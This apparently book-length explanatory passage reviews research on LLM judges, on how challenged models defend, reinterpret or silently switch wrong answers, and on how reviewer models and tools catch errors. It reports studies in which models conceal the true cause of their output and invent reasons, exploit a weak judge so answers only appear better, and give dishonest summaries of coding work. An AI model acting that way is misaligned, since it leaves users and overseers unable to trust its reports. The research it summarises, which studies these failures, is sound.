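Weak human ratings can make model judges look either better or worse than they are. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges' consistency without human labels. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer when the order is reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed this test in nearly a quarter of hard comparisons, where one model had written all the answers. People were inconsistent 33.2 per cent of the time on complex tasks. When the judges wrote explicit criteria first, their inconsistency fell by 16.1 per cent.

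How often language models agree with people as judges depends partly on the kind of verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast and fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On yes/no checklists for chemistry answers and health advice, the models agreed with the human labels 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On essays graded by level, they chose the same level as people only 14 to 30 per cent of the time, while individual human raters matched the other raters 51 per cent of the time.

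On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with graded ratings, all three judges scored below 60 per cent, the score a program would get by ignoring the replies and always giving the same ratings. The judges tended to give lower grades than people did, so they may have used the scale differently rather than missed flaws in the replies. But they also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, which may partly reflect shared errors.

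Language models judge correctness best when the answer is short and has a trustworthy reference, when one of two answers is clearly better, or when the judge can solve the problem itself. They are less reliable when checking isolated facts they don't know, giving fine-grained grades or assessing specialised writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes, another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners'.

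Defenders reply that an imperfect judge can still be useful if its error rates are known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into the estimate of how well a model performs. In the simplest version of this idea, a judge flags a share F of all answers, and the share that is actually wrong is

error rate = (F − f) / (c − f)

The reviewer in the earlier example had c = 0.6 and f = 0.1. If it flags 15 per cent of an author model's answers, the estimated error rate is (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. This is the author model's true error rate, even though 60 per cent of the flags are false alarms. Chehbouni and colleagues also accept that judges can be valuable, for example in larger and more realistic tests or in sparing people from labelling traumatic material.

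The estimate is only as accurate as the rates used to calculate it, and these change with the author model and the subject. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate on the new answers is 14 per cent instead of 10, the same 15 per cent flag rate implies that only about 2 per cent of the answers are wrong.

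## Why does a challenged model look for another route instead of admitting the mistake?

Finding an error helps the user only if the author model then accepts the objection. Often it gives a new argument for the same answer, or moves to a different answer without mentioning the first. A good explanation must also account for why the same models abandon right answers when a user merely sounds doubtful, which stubbornness would not explain.

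### Five kinds of reply

Suppose a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, and the user asks whether it is sure. The invented replies below show how the model might respond.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Admit and correct | "No, I was wrong. Clinton was born in Chicago. Donald Trump was born in New York City." |
| Apologise and give another wrong answer | "I'm sorry, that was a mistake. Michael Bloomberg was born there." |
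| Defend with new reasons | "Yes. Clinton was born in Manhattan and moved to Chicago as a child." |
| Reinterpret the question | "Yes. Clinton represented New York in the Senate, so she is a New York politician." |
| Switch silently | "Donald Trump was born in New York City." |

A retraction explicitly states that the earlier answer was wrong, and it can come without a correction. A model that retracts Clinton and then names Bloomberg has given the user another false answer. If it silently switches to Trump instead, the new answer is right, but a user who has already passed on Clinton's name isn't told that it was wrong.

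The FlipFlop experiment mainly counted changed answers. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what models write after a challenge. They asked 14 models 210 questions about facts, explanations and advice, then objected to the answers in several ways, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". A language model then classified the 32,340 replies.

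The models kept their claim in 65.0 per cent of replies, softened it in 18.4 per cent, dropped it in 15.1 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. They apologised, praised the user or expressed agreement in 85 per cent of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3 per cent. More than half of the replies offered reasoning, but only 12.0 per cent cited a named source.

An apology was again a poor sign that the model had changed its position. About a third of replies contained one, and 58.7 per cent of those kept the original claim, compared with 68.1 per cent of replies without an apology. Apologies became more common as the objection grew stronger, rising from 22.5 to 42.4 per cent of replies.

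These figures mostly describe how models treat right answers, because about 96 per cent of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so keeping the claim was usually the proper response. The classification also has no category for reinterpreting the question, so we can't tell how common that is. Keeping a claim is also hard to distinguish from softening it, and two human annotators agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69 per cent of cases.

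Models differed widely in how often they needlessly dropped a claim. DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a small older model, did so in about 40 per cent of replies, and GPT-5.2 in 0.8 per cent. But GPT-5.2 often gave up correct answers in Saadat and Nemzer's test, so a model that stands by its claims in one setting can still abandon them in another.

### Consistency with what the model has already written

The number 10,733 is prime, but a text that begins by saying it isn't will usually go on to name a factor, so a model trained on such texts is likely to name one too. When GPT-4 said that 10,733 wasn't prime, it gave the factors 3 and 3,577, whose product is 10,731. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 10,733 isn't divisible by 3.

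Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, use the term "hallucination snowballing" for when one false statement leads a model to make others that it wouldn't otherwise make. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: one on whether a number was prime, one on whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and one on whether a series of flights connected two cities.

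GPT-4 began its reply with "yes" or "no" 95.7 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4 per cent, so they usually gave an answer before writing any of the steps needed to work it out. GPT-4 was right 16.6 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 39.9 per cent. Their wrong answers came with false supporting claims, such as a factor that didn't divide the number. When the researchers asked about these claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87.0 per cent of them as false and ChatGPT 67.4 per cent.

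Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10 per cent on prime numbers and 30 per cent on flights. However, about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could recognise as false when checked separately. A mistake in an early step had the same effect as a wrong "yes" or "no". Raising the temperature made little difference.

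The experiment shows that these two models, both now very old, could often recognize their mistakes, but it doesn't prove that consistency was the cause. The new conversation removed the earlier answer and also replaced a hard question with an easy one. Every claim the researchers tested was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised the recognition rates.

A newer experiment gives stronger evidence that text in a model's reasoning influences what the model writes next. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. More than 99 per cent of the lists normally included an expected item, such as Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to avoid that item and gave a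 reason. The share of lists with the expected item fell to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the reason.

The inserted sentence was the only difference, so it caused the change. But it was an instruction to leave something out, and a list of great scientists has no single right answer. A false statement of fact might have less influence, especially if the model could easily check it.

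*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave models a student's wrong answer and had them write the faulty reasoning behind it. In one case, the model correctly worked out 18, then altered the calculation for no good reason to get 36. In another, it correctly found 10, then added an unexplained subtraction to reach 4. The models were told to end on the wrong answer, whereas a user who asks "are you sure?" gives no such instruction. Even so, the examples show that a model can work out the right answer and still write an argument for a different one.

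### What the model's internal state reveals

A model might defend its answer of Clinton because it registers the error and conceals it, or because it doesn't register the error while writing. Yang and Jia designed their experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two kinds of question. One asked for people with a given profession and birthplace, and the other asked for a child of a named parent, such as Joe Jackson.

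The researchers collected wrong answers from each model and kept only those that the same model contradicted when asked directly, for example about Clinton's birthplace. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The table shows the share of these errors that each model retracted.

| Model | Profession and birthplace | Child of a named person |
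|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Of the answers the models retracted, 77 to 99 per cent were wrong. The models could recognise their errors but seldom did so unprompted.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, on right and wrong answers to other questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. So just after writing a wrong name, a model was often in a state resembling the one that follows a right answer. Yang and Jia call this state the model's momentary belief, which can differ from the answer the model gives when asked about the same fact separately.

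They then altered the state directly. Let v be the average internal state after right answers minus the average after wrong ones. At the last token of the answer, the researchers replaced the state h with

h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting αv made the models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, and adding it cut retractions to nearly zero. The direction therefore has a causal effect on retraction. Calling it "belief" is an interpretation, though a reasonable one given how the researchers found it.

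This steering did not make the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one version of the test, Llama retracted 97 per cent of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. Since half of the test answers were right, it was retracting almost all of them, right or wrong.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. On birthplace questions, Llama stopped straight after the name 74 per cent of the time without steering. This rose to 99 per cent when the researchers steered it towards belief and fell to 0.2 per cent when they steered it away. Adding "is" after the name, with no steering, raised retractions from 25.8 to 57.4 per cent. Like "Wait" in Tsui's experiment, the added word made the model continue, which gave it a chance to write down the birthplace. Adding "is" didn't help on questions about people's children.

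Steering also changed how the model represented the name. Attention is the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers copied only this information from a steered run into an ordinary one, they reproduced nearly all of steering's effect on birthplace questions and more than half of it on the others.

Fine-tuning on examples that confirmed right answers and rejected wrong ones brought Llama's momentary belief closer to the facts. The fine-tuned model retracted 85 per cent of its known errors about birthplaces and 90 per cent of those about children. But the published precision on birthplaces implies that it also retracted about 24 per cent of its right answers. At those birthplace rates, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would correctly retract about 42 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly retract about 226.

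These results explain why a model leaves an error in place, but they don't fully explain why it argues with a user, because nobody challenged the models in this experiment. Yang and Jia also excluded reasoning models, which often write "wait, no" while working. They found a similar link between the probe and retraction in Llama 3.1 70B, but tested steering only on the small models.

### A visible answer against an opposing opinion

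A model can become more confident after seeing its own earlier answer, even when it learns nothing new. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

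A second prompt then included advice from a fictitious language model, along with that model's stated accuracy. Some versions of the prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and others replaced it with "xx". The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first.

| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Advice against the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |

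When Gemma could see its answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer. When the answer was hidden, some of the changes were due to chance, because Gemma was effectively answering the question again and might pick the other option. But showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, which chance can't explain.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Let p be its initial confidence and a the adviser's accuracy. On a question with two options, Bayes' rule gives the confidence it should have after the adviser disagrees:

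p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, that would take it to about 37 per cent, so it would switch. Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight.

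With the answer visible, opposing advice still counted about twice as much as it should. In the same example, that would lower Gemma's confidence to 46 per cent, but the 21-point boost from seeing its answer would bring it back to 67 per cent. Gemma would stay with its answer, and end up close to the correct confidence only because two errors roughly cancelled out. (These are averages over many questions, so the example is only a rough illustration.)

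This helps explain how one model can both hold on to its answers too firmly and change them too easily. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it usually adopted such an adviser's opposing answer if its own confidence was below 77 per cent, and usually kept its original answer if its confidence was higher. The change was abrupt, so a small difference in confidence could determine whether Gemma changed its answer.

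Kumaran and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that Gemma only copies a visible answer. On questions about which of two numbers was even, they replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5 per cent of the time. It changed its real, correct answers only 8.8 per cent of the time. The boost from a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another language model, which suggests that it matters whether the answer is presented as Gemma's own.

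Ni's experiment and the patch ratings collected by Khullar and colleagues gave less evidence that it matters whose work a model believes it is reading. This may be because the models saw different kinds of material. Gemma saw only a letter, so the main information it had was which person or model had chosen that letter, whereas reasoning or code can persuade a reader regardless of who wrote it.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their first answer more often when they could see it than when it was hidden. All these models are old, and Gemma had to reply in a fixed format that left no room to work through the problem. A model that can recalculate may rely less on its first answer and on the adviser.

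### Whose words the error appears to be

A model may also find and fix a mistake without naming it. Chen and colleagues studied this by inserting a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. They kept only cases where the model carried on without correcting the false step, then asked it to audit its reasoning and explicitly correct any wrong step.

In other versions, they also repeated the false step, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the step. The last column uses whichever of the outside labels worked best for each model and task.

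| Model and task | Only in the model's reasoning | Also under an outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% |

An outside label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction in ten of twelve combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The gain for gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, could be due to chance. Each combination had only 30 problems, and choosing the best of several labels makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

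Repetition alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers repeated the false step inside Qwen's own reasoning, explicit correction rose by only 6.7 points. Setting the step apart with brackets or a neutral tag raised Qwen's rate from 16.7 per cent to between 33.3 and 40.0 per cent. Adding the memory label raised it to 70.0 per cent.

The label had little effect on whether the final answer was right. Models often recalculated correctly without naming the error, as in the silent switch to Trump. General warnings didn't help them name it either. When the prompt included a warning that Qwen's previous thoughts might contain errors, its rate of explicit correction fell to 3.3 per cent.

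Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training gives models much practice in responding to claims from users and tools, but little in rejecting sentences in their own reasoning. When asked to check their reasoning, models therefore return to the familiar task of solving the problem. This may be the most direct explanation of why a challenged model looks for another route. A bare "are you sure?" doesn't repeat the disputed claim, so the model has nothing specific to reject and can produce another solution instead.

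The experiment shows that labels affect explicit correction, but it didn't test whether post-training created the habit. It also used only inserted errors that the models had already failed to correct. The problem may be much smaller in reasoning models, since DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the error in every case, however the error was labeled.

### Reasons composed afterwards

The reasons a model gives when it defends an answer may have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Hao and colleagues could check this because they knew what had changed the lists in their experiment. They asked the models why they hadn't mentioned Einstein and counted how often a model acknowledged the inserted reason.

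| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The extreme reason was hatred of humans, and the plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The models often gave respectable reasons of their own, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields, instead of acknowledging these. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers appear to have asked the question even when the expected item was still on the list.

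Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and report that internal patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were active while the model gave its invented explanations. The large gap between extreme and plausible reasons suggests that how acceptable a reason is affects whether a model discloses it. But an active pattern doesn't establish an intention to deceive, and a model can produce a false explanation because it sounds like a typical answer to "why?".

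*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares a model's explanations to confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives a false account of their own behaviour. It cites a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people gave plausible reasons for their preferences that didn't match how they had chosen. The comparison applies only to the form of the explanation, since nobody has shown that a model is sincere in the way a person is.

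A model's written reasoning is also more informative on some questions than on others. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model's belief about the answer was weak. When the belief was strong, the model mostly gave the same answer with or without written reasoning. A long defence of a strongly held answer may therefore tell the user little that the first answer didn't.

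Models can be much more willing to admit a mistake when someone tells them the right answer. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer's age and gender. Lee then revealed the right labels and asked the models to explain their choices. Across 603 such conversations, the models blamed the text or the setup, or stood by their original reasoning, in only four explanations.

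A model could admit its mistakes fluently and still have poor judgment. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. But when it had no information about where the answers came from, it matched only 23 per cent of them correctly, less than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while stating an average confidence of 88 per cent. GPT-4o did almost as badly, matching 25 per cent correctly, but it mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations, so the number of mistakes each model had to explain can't account for the difference in how often they mentioned it.

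Each conversation was separate, so DeepSeek could not learn from its earlier explanations. The study used only three texts and counted words instead of judging what each explanation meant. Still, its results are evidence against the idea that models generally refuse to admit mistakes. Lee gave the models the correct answer, which left them little to dispute, whereas a user who asks "are you sure?" only expresses doubt.

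### Training that rewards looking right

A model may evade a challenge because its training rewarded answers that look good. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning usually combines correctness, helpfulness, style and user preferences into one score. A convincing wrong answer may get a higher score than an admission of failure.

OpenAI tried to remove this conflict by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession. After answering, the model received a system message asking it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and report any uncertainties. During training, OpenAI gave the confession a separate reward based only on its honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the original answer.

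In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence, which made the letter look correct. It wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. If this is a share of all cases, as OpenAI's definition suggests, the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

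Another OpenAI experiment, which deliberately used a weak judge to score both answers and confessions, offers more direct evidence about rewards. The model learned to exploit the judge, so its answers seemed to improve while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. Rewarding apparent success made the answers worse in this setup, but an honest report was still the easiest way to earn the confession reward. The experiment was artificial and fairly small, so it doesn't establish how much ordinary training contributes to evasive replies.

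Confessions are unlikely to expose a stable false belief. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Similarly, Yang and Jia found that models seldom retracted an answer while their internal state represented it as correct. Honesty training can make a model report only the errors it detects.

Training can also teach a model to look for another route. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Both habits help while a model is working on a problem, but if the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that drops a failed approach earns no extra reward for telling the user about it.

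Newer models do better on some honesty tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of this drop between related models suggests that misleading reports are not inevitable in language models.

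Another test, MASK, measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for that model and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But a model can do well on MASK while giving many confidently wrong answers, because a false statement counts as honest if the model believes it. The test also doesn't measure whether a model retracts an answer after discovering it was wrong.

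### How the explanations fit together

Several of these causes can affect the same conversation. When a model writes "Hillary Clinton", its internal state may resemble the one that follows a right answer, so it ends the reply without checking the name. If the user then objects, the model's earlier answer in the conversation makes it more likely to keep the name, while the objection makes it more likely to change it. Both effects can occur whether the name is right or wrong, so the model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

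If the model keeps its answer, a consistent continuation will include reasons for it, which the model may make up as it writes. If it changes its answer, it can solve the problem again without mentioning the first attempt. The model is more likely to retract the disputed claim explicitly if the claim is presented as someone else's words or if training has rewarded honest reports.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have shown by direct intervention that internal belief, a visible answer and role labels can change a model's behaviour. But the belief experiments steered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the work on visible answers relied mainly on one 12-billion-parameter model, and role labels made little or no difference to some reasoning models. Snowballing is still only a plausible explanation for results from 2023, and the role of ordinary reward training is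 still largely inferred.

Reasoning models check their work before they answer, so a user who challenges one of their remaining errors may get a longer and better-argued defence, even if these models make fewer mistakes overall.

Reinterpreting the question could let a model keep its answer after it remembers a fact that contradicts it. A model that has just written that Clinton was born in Chicago can't consistently add that she was born in New York City, but it can keep her name by treating the question as one about politicians who represented New York. If this explanation is right, reinterpretation should be more common after slips than after stable false beliefs, because the model has the contradicting fact only in a slip.

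## What makes a reviewer find errors it would otherwise miss?

A reviewer is more likely to find an error if it has information the author model lacked, or if its developers trained it to find faults. The information can come from a source it reads or a program it runs. Sometimes the information is already in the model's weights, and a more specific question is enough to bring it out.

### Checking one claim at a time

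Chain-of-Verification, the 2023 method that the Clinton example comes from, relies on such questions. A single model does all the work without looking anything up:

1. It writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, which is now a very old model. When they asked it for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, only about 17 per cent of the names were right. When they asked about each name separately, it answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly. With the method, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

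The model did better when it answered questions about its draft without seeing the draft. On short biographies, an automatic fact-checker found support for 55.9 per cent of the facts in the original drafts. This rose to 60.8 per cent when the model wrote and answered its questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7 per cent when it answered each question in a separate prompt without the draft. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4 per cent.

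The wording of the questions also mattered. On a harder set of lists, 22 per cent of the final names were right when the model asked itself open questions, and 19 per cent when it asked yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true, so "Where was Clinton born?" is a better test than "Was Clinton born in New York?"

Models can now split an answer into claims quite reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. "She was born in Chicago", for example, can't be checked without knowing who "she" is. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that splitting an answer too finely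 adds noise, while splitting it too little makes a search less likely to find evidence against a false claim.

Better questions can help a reviewer notice a slip but don't give it facts it lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer without outside data.

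### Reading the evidence

How much a source helps depends on how much searching and reading the reviewer has to do. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same claims with different amounts of evidence. The models decided whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was inconclusive. The claims came from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media.

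The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for the three verdicts. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Evidence | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |
| A long extract containing that passage | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |

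When given the deciding passage, the small models did almost as well as the large ones, but they fell behind when they had to find it among several pages. Real searches are harder still, because the researchers made sure the extracts here included the passage whenever people had found one. Even with an average of more than nine candidate pages per claim, people couldn't settle 29 per cent of the claims, so a reviewer needs to be able to answer "unknown".

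Showing the reviewer the whole answer can undo the benefit of the evidence. When the small model LLM-jp-4 was also given the original question and the full answer, it marked 93 per cent of claims as supported, up from 54 per cent, despite instructions to judge only the one claim. Its score fell from 0.741 to 0.370. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.776 to 0.714, and Claude Sonnet 5's only from 0.761 to 0.750.

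A model with a search engine may not use what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this failure with facts that changed after the models' training ended. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 23.3 per cent of the open questions correctly. A reviewer trained on text from the same period is likely to have the same outdated facts, so a source is especially useful for checking such answers.

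In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), web search substantially improved GPT models but made Gemini models worse. Some of the benefit of search may have come from reading the answer, because in 46 per cent of cases GPT-4o with search linked to the article whose verdict it was meant to predict. Giving the search-equipped models selected summaries of relevant fact-checks raised macro-F1 by 0.16 to 0.64.

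#### Snippets or whole documents

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic checkers on claims from long AI-written research reports. SAFE, an older checker, judges claims using the short snippets that a search engine displays. GPT-Researcher gathers and summarises whole pages. DeepFact-Eval, the paper's own system, also asks detailed questions about each document. The catch rates in the table are approximate because they are derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

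| Checker | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | not given |

With GPT-4.1, SAFE caught slightly more unsupported claims than DeepFact-Eval, but only because it rejected most claims, including true ones whose evidence it failed to find. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and accepted almost any claim on a topic its sources discussed. Reading documents closely for specific details avoided both problems but cost more than $100 for a report with 100 claims.

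DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage, because experts settled the correct labels partly by examining its verdicts. The experts needed the help, since PhD-level specialists working alone on reports in their own fields judged only 60.8 per cent of a set of hidden test claims correctly. Most of these claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed many of the errors.

The experts' accuracy reached 90.9 per cent after three rounds of examining the checkers' verdicts and evidence. In the first round, a checker's verdict corrected the experts on 22.4 per cent of the claims and misled them on 2.8 per cent. Passing a flagged answer to a person therefore works much better if the evidence is included.

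### Running the code and checking the proof

Running a program often gives the best evidence of whether it works. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that feed error messages and test results back to the model so it can repair its code. One of them, CRITIC, also uses search engines and fact-checkers, and its creators argue that reliable improvement comes largely from the tools' feedback, not from self-criticism.

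Tools can also inform a judge's verdict. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a tool runs the code in two competing answers, sometimes with newly written tests, and the judge receives the results before choosing between the answers. The researchers had to build a separate tool for arithmetic because their code checker didn't work well on mathematics.

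A test covers only the cases someone thought to include. If a function should count business days and no test includes a Saturday, a version that counts Saturdays will pass. The survey therefore treats the result of a run as evidence about the behaviour the specification covers, not as proof that the whole task is complete.

Computer-checked proofs come closest to removing this uncertainty. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel isn't trained on text, so it can't have picked up the same errors as a model, and the fluency of an argument doesn't affect the result. For a complete proof in Lean, the kernel catches nearly all invalid steps and raises almost no false alarms.

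Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its writer meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A person who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean also doesn't check assumptions about the world. If a proof assumed that Hillary Clinton was born in New York City, Lean would accept every conclusion that follows from that assumption. Checking the statement and its definitions is much less work for a person than checking the whole proof, because they are usually far shorter.

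### Is a second model's verdict only an opinion?

Some critics argue that a second model without sources gives only an opinion, and that calling this verification is misleading. The reviewer may repeat the first model's assumptions or approve an invented citation, and its agreement adds no evidence anyone can inspect. Ordinary software can settle some questions exactly, such as whether a cited page exists or contains a quoted sentence, so asking a model to judge these adds needless doubt.

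One reply is that an opinion counts as evidence if its error rates are known. For a reviewer with catch rate c and false-alarm rate f,

odds of an error after a flag = earlier odds × c/f

odds of an error after approval = earlier odds × (1 − c)/(1 − f)

A reviewer can provide information about whether an answer is wrong without consulting any sources. If the author is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the odds of an error start at 1 to 9. If the reviewer flags 60 per cent of wrong answers (c = 0.6) and 10 per cent of correct ones (f = 0.1), a flag multiplies those odds by 6. This raises the chance of an error to 40 per cent, while approval lowers it to 4.7 per cent.

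The reply fails for errors that both models share. If the reviewer holds the same false belief, c may be no higher than f for that kind of question, and its verdict leaves the odds unchanged. A user who sees one approval usually knows neither rate. The critics are therefore mostly right about isolated facts such as birthplaces, but their argument is weaker for proofs and short programs, where the answer itself contains most of what a reviewer needs. Sources don't remove the need for judgement, because a model may find the right passage and still misread it.

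### Training a critic

A critic model is trained to point out faults in answers. Its developers must decide which criticisms to reward, which is hard because a criticism can be detailed and plausible but wrong.

OpenAI found one way round this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings for preference training, described earlier for assistants. Contractors could recognise a good criticism more easily because they knew the planted bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

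Raters preferred a model's criticism to a human reviewer's 63 per cent of the time on naturally occurring bugs. Models also caught substantially more planted bugs than the paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. However, the models invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Criticisms that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

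CriticGPT also found faults in answers on other subjects. It reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, and people rechecked those in which it reported a problem. In 24 per cent of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated supposedly flawless answers without seeing a criticism, only 6 per cent received similarly low ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

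#### Rewarding the revision

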